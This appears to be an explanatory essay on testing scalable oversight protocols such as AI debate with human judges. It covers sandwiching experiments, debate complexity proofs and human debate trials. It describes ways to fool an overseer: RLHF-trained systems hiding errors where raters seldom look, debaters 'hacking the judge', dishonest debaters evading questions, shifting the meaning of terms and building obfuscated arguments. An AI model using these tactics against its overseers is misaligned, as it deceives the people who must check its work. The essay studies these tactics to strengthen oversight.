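# Testing Scalable Oversight Protocols with Human Judgement Data

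## What scalable oversight protocols are and why they must be tested on people

Scalable oversight is the problem of correctly judging and rewarding an AI system's work when people cannot efficiently judge it unaided. AI safety researchers have proposed several protocols, which are fixed rules for who says what to whom and how a person's answer becomes a verdict on the work or a reward in training. The judge is the person who gives the verdict, or a model standing in for that person. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states the problem in similar terms and describes the protocols' common idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people judge reliably.

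Suppose a ministry asks an AI agent whether a training scheme raised participants' wages. Some hours later the agent returns a cleaned data set, several thousand lines of code, a regression model, and a twelve-page report estimating a 6% gain. The official who supervises the agent has one afternoon to check the work. She can read the report, run the code and look up a few figures, but she cannot retrace every choice the agent made. One of those choices made the scheme look better than it was. The agent dropped everyone with no recorded wage, and most of those people were participants who had not found work.

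Developers commonly train such agents with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the official gives the wage study a high mark, she rewards the dropped rows along with everything else. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Training also makes the mistakes that raters notice rarer, because they lower the agent's reward, but does not penalise the ones that raters overlook. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the remaining errors are concentrated where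 reviewers are least likely to look. Hiring more raters helps only a little, because averaging their scores removes rating errors that differ from one rater to the next but not systematic errors, which many raters share.

### The main protocols

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in short alternating statements, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) made the game zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. For example, one debater might tell the official about the dropped rows. The other might answer that there were few of them, and the first would then cite the count, which the official can look up.

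Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single AI system argues for one answer, and a judge questions it before deciding what to believe. The system usually argues for the right answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), it also has the same structure as everyday use, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

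In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The next version of the model trains on the combined result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the scheme, though Christiano and Amodei expected only later versions of the scheme to use feedback from actual people.

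*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling as its long-run plan. People still rate a model's work, as in RLHF, but other models assist them. They first train these assistants on smaller evaluation jobs, such as checking the wage study's code, and then rate the whole work with their help. According to the summary *New safety research agenda*, the scheme depends on behaviour being easier to evaluate than to produce.

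Critique is a simple kind of rater assistance, which is AI help for a person rating or checking AI output. A critic model points out flaws in another model's output, and the person checks whether each alleged flaw is real before giving the rating. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) bases the method on the assumption that verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

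All of these protocols make some form of that assumption. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI at hard tasks, Leike (2024) says their common theme is that evaluation should be easier than generation, and evaluation with help easier still. But a smaller question can still be hard. "Does dropping people with no recorded wage distort the estimate?" is a much smaller question than "Is this study right?", yet an official without statistical training may well get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues object that current protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, whereas experts will still disagree about some subtasks in research. They still see value in dividing the work, provided that each part is easier to judge than the whole.

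These protocols are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production.

### Testing a protocol while experts still know the answer

To test an oversight protocol, researchers need work that the overseers cannot check themselves and a record of whether that work was correct. They can get both by choosing a task that experts can check and non-experts cannot. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts use the protocol to get reliable work out of the model, with no help from the experts. Only afterwards do the experts supply the ground truth, the correct answer that the non-experts did not have. For instance, the official could supervise the wage study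 through a debate, and an econometrician could then establish whether her verdict was correct. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people without software expertise who supervise a model as it drafts requirements for a program.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a first small version, run at the AI company Anthropic. In place of experts, it used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and others from QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story. The protocol was simple. Participants talked to a chatbot that often makes mistakes, then answered the question. The percentages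 of correct answers were as follows.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The first row shows how well the judge does alone, the second how well the model does alone, and the last how much room for improvement remains. Here the judge and model together beat either one alone. But the averages come from four people per task, after the experimenters had removed one participant from each group who outscored the model without any help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which supervisors of a real unsolved task would not. They were imperfectly calibrated too, meaning that how sure they were did not fully match how often they were right. Among the answers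 on which their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 81% were right on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. *Confirmation bias* (2026) later reanalysed earlier gains of this sort and found that they probably owed something to knowledge that the people had and the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

The model's score when it works alone also gives the deference baseline, the accuracy a judge would reach by always accepting the model's answer. A judge who improves from 57% to 63% with an assistant that is right 66% of the time would have done better by agreeing every time. In consultancy the baseline is 50%, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and in debate there is no single answer to defer to. A judge who scores 75% is therefore well above the baseline with a consultant, but below it with an assistant that is right 90% of the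 time. *Confirmation bias* notes that people who believe a system knows more than they do are more at risk of accepting its errors, so judges are likely to defer.

Overall accuracy can hide that habit. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared committees of three raters with AI models on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The committees alone answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. When the raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong in its own separate attempt, and rose on those it got right. When Google's Gemini instead divided the task and filled in most of the parts, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the fall was nearly the same.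 The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused these changes. However, an overseer is needed for the questions that the model gets wrong, and a test that reports only an average will miss a loss of accuracy on them.

When experts are not available, experimenters can put a judge at a disadvantage by creating an information gap, in which the AI sees material that the judge does not. Irving and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2018, when hardly any AI system was more capable than a person at a task worth debating. They described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their demonstration, two programs saw a handwritten digit and debated which digit it was by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% of the time when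 the debaters chose the six. Later experiments used a person as the judge and a short story instead of a digit.

An information gap gives clean data, because the judge cannot know the answer beforehand and the experimenter always does. But it imitates only one kind of weakness, which is lack of access to the text. A reader who has not seen a story will understand any sentence that a debater quotes from it, whereas the official has the whole wage study on her desk and may not understand the line that matters. For a similar reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no text from their judges and had a strong model debate unfamiliar scientific topics before lay people.

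Leike stresses that sandwiching is limited because one day there will be no better-informed people to hire. For that case, he suggests planting a flaw in a piece of work and checking whether the overseer finds it. The experimenter does not need to know how good the original was, only that the altered copy is probably worse. The difficulty is planting flaws that resemble the ones AI systems produce.

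### Four uses of human data

Experiments with people serve different purposes, and data that suit one may be useless for another. The most basic purpose is to measure how often judges make mistakes and what they get wrong. To do this, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. They found that people's mistakes correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). Human judgement therefore adds information that a second model would not, although none of the methods they tried for combining human and model judgements helped much on average.

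End-to-end tests run a whole protocol, from question to verdict, and compare the verdicts with ground truth. They show whether the parts work together, but when a judge reaches the wrong verdict, they do not by themselves show whether the judge, the debaters or the rules caused the error.

Developers also need human data to train and select judges, and to build models that imitate them. Training a large AI system takes far more verdicts than people have time to give. Irving and colleagues planned from the start to have a model predict the human verdict in most debates, and to check the model by showing the same debates to both it and people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training by debate with a weaker model as the judge throughout. The researchers warn that without restrictions on the debaters, the default outcome is "hacking the judge", in which the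 debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also warn that their set-up differs in important ways from people overseeing a superhuman system.

The results of Carro and colleagues are a reason to check model judges against people before using them as substitutes. Debate raised the accuracy of their human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges with no planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The models started much higher and had less to gain, so the contrast is not due only to differences between people and machines. Still, it shows that a protocol's effect on one kind of judge does not predict its effect on another.

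The last use of people is to play the AI's part. UK AISI recommends this when models are not yet capable enough to carry out a protocol. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used members of New York University's debate team as a proxy for AI systems more skilled at argument than those available at the time. Human debaters can expose a loophole in the rules before any model can exploit it, as happened in the first human debate experiments. But they also bring habits that a trained model may lack, such as a reluctance to lie, so Irving and colleagues advised assigning one player the dishonest side.

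### The assumption that only people can test

Proofs that debate leads to correct verdicts model the judge as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers each small question put to it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the oracle is a function that takes a question, written as a string of zeros and ones, and returns a single bit, yes or no. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired or have prior opinions about training schemes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for a broad class of problems the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the debate. Oversight then takes little human time, but the verdict depends heavily on the few answers the judge gives.

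Some theorists build human error into their models. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the weaker assumption that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, without anyone knowing which. That fraction depends on which questions are counted. People may answer nearly all the questions they normally meet correctly, but err much more often on the unusual ones that skilled debaters would steer them to. Experimenters therefore have to collect answers to the questions that debates actually produce, because an error rate from an ordinary survey may not apply to them. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the person carries out the checks, and the guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person performs it incorrectly. Anyone applying the result has to supply both rates for their own case.

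No proof can provide those numbers. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have studied them little, even though human judgements enter alignment training at every stage. Irving and colleagues called the practical success of debate an empirical question about real systems and "actual human judges". They worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs rather than whether its logic holds. Their theory implies that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capability limits debate in practice. They left it to experiments to determine whether people are above that threshold.

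## Proofs about debate that take human judgement as given

Computer scientists have proved several theorems about what debate can achieve with a reliable judge. Most of these theorems model the judge as the human-judgement oracle and assume its answers are correct.

### Narrowing a dispute to one line

In 2018, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that can do only short calculations. They worked out which questions it could settle by judging two debaters who always make the best possible move, and found that this class of questions is very large.

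Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of eight numbers: 12, 9, 15, 11, 8, 14, 10 and 13. The true total is 92, but Alice claims 95. The judge has time to look up one number and do a few small additions. Under the rules, Alice must give a total for each half of the list, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

1. Alice claims that the first four numbers add up to 47 and the last four to 48. Together these make 95, so the judge lets her go on. Bob disputes the 48.
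2. Alice splits the 48 into 22 for the fifth and sixth numbers and 26 for the last two. Bob disputes the 26.
3. Alice splits the 26 into 10 and 16. Bob disputes the 16.
4. The judge looks up the eighth number, finds 13, and rules against Alice.

Alice could have hidden the error in a different half, but she could not have removed it, because if a total is wrong, the sum she gives for at least one half must also be wrong. If her total had been right, she could have answered truthfully throughout, and any number Bob picked would have matched. Each round halves the part of the list in dispute, so a list of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds.

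The same reasoning covers disputes that resemble a game. Alice's claim is true if she has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another good move, and so on until the judge can check the position directly. The tree of possible moves and replies is far too large to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both sides play perfectly, the side that is right wins.

Irving and colleagues used this reasoning to prove that their judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns and counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. A judge who sees only one system's answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found.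 Most researchers believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies only, and they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Debaters with limited time

Bob won in the example because he knew the true totals. If the debate were about the number of primes below 2²⁰⁰, the judge would still have an easy job, checking some 200 rounds of simple arithmetic and then testing whether one number is prime. But Bob could not feasibly compute the true counts. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second. Without the true counts, Bob cannot tell which half is false, whereas Alice can make up numbers instantly. Human debaters in later experiments ran into a related problem, the obfuscated argument, which has so many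 parts that neither side can find the flaw.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols that limit the computation an honest debater needs. In the simplest ones, an honest debater needs little more computation than doing the task once, and can still win against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge needs much less computation than either debater, so the method is called doubly efficient because it is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

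The drawback is a smaller class of problems, because people would have to be able to check the task in full if they had time to read a complete record of the work. A long data analysis might qualify, but counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰ does not.

In the simplest protocol for such tasks, Alice writes out every step of the work. Bob names one step he believes is wrong, and the judge checks it against the earlier steps it relies on. The number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the work. Some versions also let the participants cross-examine separate copies of a debater. The copies cannot see each other's answers, so it is harder for a dishonest debater to stay consistent. With a language model, developers can create such a copy by removing the earlier messages from its context.

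Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the protocol mainly for training. The debaters use what they have learned about people to predict how a person would answer each question, and only the judge's questions go to human raters. After training, the debate still runs but involves no people, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. Raters' mistakes during training could therefore affect later answers that no person checks.

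### Judges who disagree with each other

Raters often give different answers to the same question. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a stochastic oracle, which answers yes to each question with a probability fixed for that question. Asking it the same question again is like picking another rater at random from the same crowd.

Their example is an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It is instructed to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and predicts that three-quarters of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who say it has such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

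But small errors add up. Alice could shift each prediction by too little for anyone to notice, and over thousands of steps this could reverse the conclusion. To prevent this, the theorem requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly the conclusion depends on the human answers. If the chance of a yes changes by at most some amount on each question, the chance that the whole procedure ends in a yes must change by less than K times that amount.

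In symbols, let a(z) be the probability that the raters answer yes to question z. Let F(x) be the probability that the whole procedure, relying on those raters, answers yes to problem x. Let a′ and F′ be the same quantities for any other crowd of raters. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if:

max over x of |F(x) − F′(x)| < K × max over z of |a(z) − a′(z)|

For example, suppose a procedure approves a study only if raters pass all 100 of its steps. Raters who always pass every step will approve the study every time, while raters who pass each step 99% of the time will approve it only 37% of the time. A change of one percentage point per step therefore lowers the chance of approval by 63 points. For still smaller changes, the ratio of the drop in approval to the change per step approaches 100, so K must be 100. By contrast, a procedure that checks only one randomly chosen step has a K of about 1.

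The number of human answers that the protocol needs grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it constant when K is fixed, but it is very large. With K = 1, their protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the single disputed question, because the judge must detect an error of only 1/600 in Alice's prediction. The version of the proof that they checked by computer uses different constants. But even an ordinary opinion poll would need up to about 350,000 answers for a margin of error that small. For the study with 100 steps, the published formula gives some 200 billion answers, and having people check every step would be far less work.

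For a single debate, the protocol also guarantees only that the verdict is correct at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure but requires more human answers. No experiment with people could run this protocol as written, but an experiment could test its assumption that the share of people who answer yes is stable and predictable.

### How little the judge has to read

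*Debate is efficient with your time* introduces Debate Query Complexity, a measure of the judge's effort. It is the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the question and the debate transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict.

The main bound applies to computations written as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. If the circuit has s gates, Bob needs log₂(s) bits to identify one. The judge reads those bits and three more (Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs) and checks whether the three values are consistent. The judge therefore reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

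For a circuit with s = 2³⁰ gates (slightly over a billion), log₂(s) is 30, so the judge reads at most 33 bits. Doubling the number of gates raises this limit by one bit.

The paper uses the same trick to shorten debates in general. One debater writes out the original judge's calculation, the other points to an error in it, and a new judge checks only that point. As a result, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the question in bits. No protocol can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits if every bit of the question matters. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

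For a question of a million bits, log₂(n) is about 20. The paper says verification takes around 20 bits however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that circuit had n² gates, the formula would give about 43 bits, which is still very few.

These figures do not translate directly into human effort. Of the 33 bits in the example, 30 only identify where the judge should look, whereas a person judging one step of a real argument may have to read several pages. Even a judge who misread only one bit in a hundred, independently each time, would read all 33 correctly just 72% of the time. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves out the human-judgement oracle. The paper lists both limits as open problems, along with testing whether debates between real language models need as few queries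 as the theory predicts.

### Proofs with a single AI system

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues honestly. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) think this may be unrealistic and study protocols in which a single system has to convince the judge.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single system with unlimited computing power can convince a fast judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, and will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one. But the proof needs an exact mathematical description of the task, and nobody can describe a person's judgement that way. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol with a single system covers every task that relies on a black box. For example, if a conclusion depends on each of a thousand human answers, the system can change it by misreporting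 just one. The judge would have to check them all to catch this, whereas in a debate the opponent would point to the false answer.

Chen and colleagues get round this by restricting the tasks. They call a computation ε-robust if its conclusion stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. In one of their protocols, the system first commits to a full list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic method that stops it from altering the list later. The judge then picks entries at random and asks people those questions.

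Suppose the list has 1,000 answers and ε is 5%. If the system misreported 50 answers or fewer, the conclusion is still correct. If it misreported more than 50, then 60 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks depends on 1/ε, not on the length of the list. The cryptography protects only against systems with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against systems with unlimited computing power, but it needs more checks when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

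The paper has a separate result for black boxes that behave like a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. In this case, the judge needs only one query. The paper gives a database such as the web as an example, and does not suggest that human judgement has this form.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural to require when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote would not correct systematic errors.

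### What the proofs assume about people

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work. With the proofs, we can say more exactly what that input must be like. The table restates the proofs' assumptions as quantities that an experiment could measure.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What an experiment could measure |
|---|---|---|
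| People answer small questions correctly | All the proofs | The error rate on the final questions that real debates produce, for topics where experimenters know the ground truth |
| Asking again gives the same answer | The 2018 theorem, Debate Query Complexity and the simplest doubly-efficient protocols | How often people reverse their own answers some weeks later |
| Asking again gives an independent answer with the same probability of a yes | Doubly-efficient debate with a stochastic oracle | How much the share of yes answers differs between randomly chosen panels, and between one month and the next |
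| Nothing but the question affects the answer | All the proofs | The difference in answers between judges who have read the debate and judges who see only its final question |
| Debaters can predict people's answers | Doubly-efficient debate | The gap between the share of yes answers that a model predicts and the share that raters give |
| The conclusion survives small changes in the answers | Doubly-efficient debate with a stochastic oracle, and robust single-system proofs | How often the conclusion changes when one panel's answers replace another's |

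Some of the proofs build the assumption of correct answers into their definitions, which makes it easy to overlook. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that work on both debate and single-system proofs treats human judgements as defining what is correct. If three-quarters of raters see a flaw in the caffeine study that is not there, Alice wins by predicting their mistake, and the review leaves out a sound study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it as an open problem to extend their results to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

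The error rate is also hard to measure on questions without a known answer, where it matters most. A reader raised this objection to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. One reply was that experimenters could compare ordinary answers with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. That would give a rough estimate, provided the experimenters also knew which questions the debates were likely to produce.

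A small question can still be hard. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow it down to a single inference, but it uses some terms the judge doesn't know. Researchers should therefore also measure accuracy on short questions that contain unfamiliar concepts.

There is already some evidence that people disagree about small steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. This variation conflicts with modelling human judgement as an oracle that always gives the same answer. A stochastic oracle allows for disagreement, but only if the share of yes answers stays the same from one panel to the next.

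The assumption about framing rules out only influences from outside the text of the question, such as how confident a debater sounded or which side spoke last. The oracle may answer a reworded question differently, because formally it is a different question. To test the assumption, experimenters could randomly assign judges to read either the whole debate or only its final question. They could also vary the wording, because in practice the debaters would write much of the text that the judge reads. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) finds that even a correct verdict does not control how the debaters framed the evidence.

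*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol for problems that are stable enough, meaning that a few wrong sub-claims do not change the conclusion. It also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box. To go further, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge, and human judgement data from experiments could show which assumptions are realistic.

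## Human debates on physics problems, and arguments nobody could refute

In 2019 a team at OpenAI began trying out debate with people in every role. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate proposal, later told Filan in the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he had hired the researcher Beth Barnes to do this work. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debates the team held in the second half of 2019.

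The team used human experts as stand-ins for AI systems that know more than their overseers. A physicist whose pay depends on how good their answers look to a layperson has much the same incentive as a model trained with RLHF. If the team could find rules that reliably get laypeople honest answers from experts, developers could train AI systems under similar rules.

Two people who understood a physics problem well debated it before a judge who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

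The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into exactly that much.)

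The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They preferred physics because it forces judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

Good questions were hard to find. For one question, about the odd behaviour of slinkies, videos settled the answer but none of the debaters could explain it. The team did not expect debate to work when a debater can only say "I have seen it happen". Several other questions turned out to be underspecified, because the team found a reasonable case for a different answer while preparing the dishonest side.

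At first Barnes and colleagues planned a statistical study. Debaters would write statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy before they read anything and after they read a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one. They dropped the plan, partly because the workers rushed. Debates were still unreliable when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem.

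From then on, the team held debates mainly to find ways a dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules after each one they found. They did not publish the number of debates or the judges' overall accuracy. Barnes told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they did. The debates are good evidence that particular loopholes exist, since one example is enough to show that, but we can't estimate from them how often debate fails.

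### Evasion and ambiguity

In the free-form debates, dishonest debaters often avoided difficult questions by changing the subject. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question in return. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters could also frame the problem misleadingly and then say only things that were true within that framing.

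Barnes asked Filan to imagine a layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The physicists can tell which alleged mistake to look into, but the listener can't, so more attentive judges would not have solved the problem. The team therefore wrote rules that let the debaters use their own knowledge to steer the debate.

Under these rules, each debater supports their position in each round with two to four short claims and lists objections to the other side's argument. Each debater then concedes or challenges the objections against them. The next round deals with only one of the challenged objections. This continues until the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds or have nothing left to challenge, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the final round. This procedure is a practical version of the narrowing in the 2018 proof.

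The team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue to make the test harder. In a later version, whoever chooses the objection loses a small part of their score each time. An honest debater earns the points back by exposing a real mistake, but a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding one.

Irving has also changed his mind about the judge. In his 2018 proposal, the judge stays silent until the verdict, but he later told Filan that judges need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood something.

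Narrowing the debate created a new problem. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, which is too few to define every term, so a dishonest debater could change what a word meant from one round to the next. "The iceberg" was one such term. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that an iceberg's displacement rises when the air inside it escapes, and that the water must therefore overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first claim may be true, but the overflow does not follow. If it means the ice and the air together, the overflow would follow, but the first claim is false. A judge who concentrates on one half of the argument does not notice that the term means something different in the other half.

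The team added cross-examination to fix this problem. A debater can question a copy of their opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the ambiguous statement. That copy does not know which half of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the half that fails under it. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

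Cross-examination involves questioning a debater as they were earlier in the debate, which is easy with a language model but impossible with people. Barnes and colleagues suggested approximations, such as teams of two in which one member has seen only the earlier part of the debate and has to answer for the other. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues also wrote that it seemed to help in practice, but they gave no figures.

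### Arguments too large to refute

A dishonest debater could also make an argument so large that neither side knew where it went wrong. The team could not fix this problem by changing the rules.

Barnes gave Filan an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two huge primes. Nobody has publicly found these primes, but a quick test shows that the number is not prime. Suppose Alice argues that it is prime, though both she and Bob know that she is wrong.

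1. If RSA-2048 had factors, one of them would be smaller than its square root. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.
2. Nine of her ten claims are true and one is false. Bob knows this, but he does not know which one is false, because neither debater can work out where the factor is. He picks a range at random.
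3. Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and claims again that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks at random again, and they go on in this way.
4. Eventually the range contains a single number. The judge checks it, finds that it does not divide RSA-2048, and rules for Alice.

If each range is equally likely to contain the factor, Bob has one chance in ten of picking the right range in the first round. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked correctly every time is one in a million.

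Bob could present the quick test as evidence instead. Alice would reply that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake, although she cannot say where. A judge might well side with Bob here, because the proof is short and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048.

The trick also works without cryptography. Let F be the false answer. Alice picks any statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, her second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false, so exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. She can split each claim in a similar way, and after ten rounds her argument has 1,024 parts, only one of which is false.

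Barnes argued both sides of a physics question about water squirting from pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle led to the wrong answer, but she could not find the faulty step.

These arguments succeed because the rules treat an argument as correct if the opponent cannot point to a flaw. That is reasonable if the opponent can find any flaw that exists. With an obfuscated argument, however, Alice benefits because Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, even though she doesn't know either. Rejecting every long argument that an opponent calls flawed would not help, because dishonest debaters could then defeat honest experts by calling correct arguments flawed. The two situations look almost the same to a judge, since in both, one debater insists that there is a mistake somewhere and nearly every step that anyone checks is correct.

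Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can make arguments nobody could refute. After writing and reviewing a number of these arguments, the team concluded that a debater could become good at making them with practice. Barnes was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

She also described knowledge that is hard to defend step by step. A physicist may have learned from experience that some types of problem are easier to solve by thinking about energy than about forces. To prove this in a debate, the physicist would have to recall how well each method had worked on every earlier problem.

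For knowledge of this kind, Barnes described a different approach called imitative generalisation. Developers would search for written instructions that people find plausible and that help them label known examples correctly. People would then apply the instructions to new examples, and a model would learn from their labels. If every husky in a set of photographs were standing in snow, a model might learn to recognise snow, but people would reject the instruction "a husky is a dog in the snow". Barnes said nobody yet had a version that looked workable.

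### Making the dishonest debater find the mistake

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument, which is often far too long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) presents a protocol that still narrows the debate. Bob only has to estimate how likely Alice's sub-claims are to be true, rather than find the flaw in her argument, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

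1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge answers a small question, and Bob's probability is compared with the judge's answer.

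Alice earns points if she correctly named the direction of Bob's error, with the amount depending on the size of the error, and loses points if she got the direction wrong. In the earlier rounds, she can also earn points when Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with the one he gave before. Bob loses as many points as Alice gains.

Suppose Alice tries her argument about RSA-2048 again. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one of her claims about the ten ranges is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. So he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his estimate of 0% for the whole argument.

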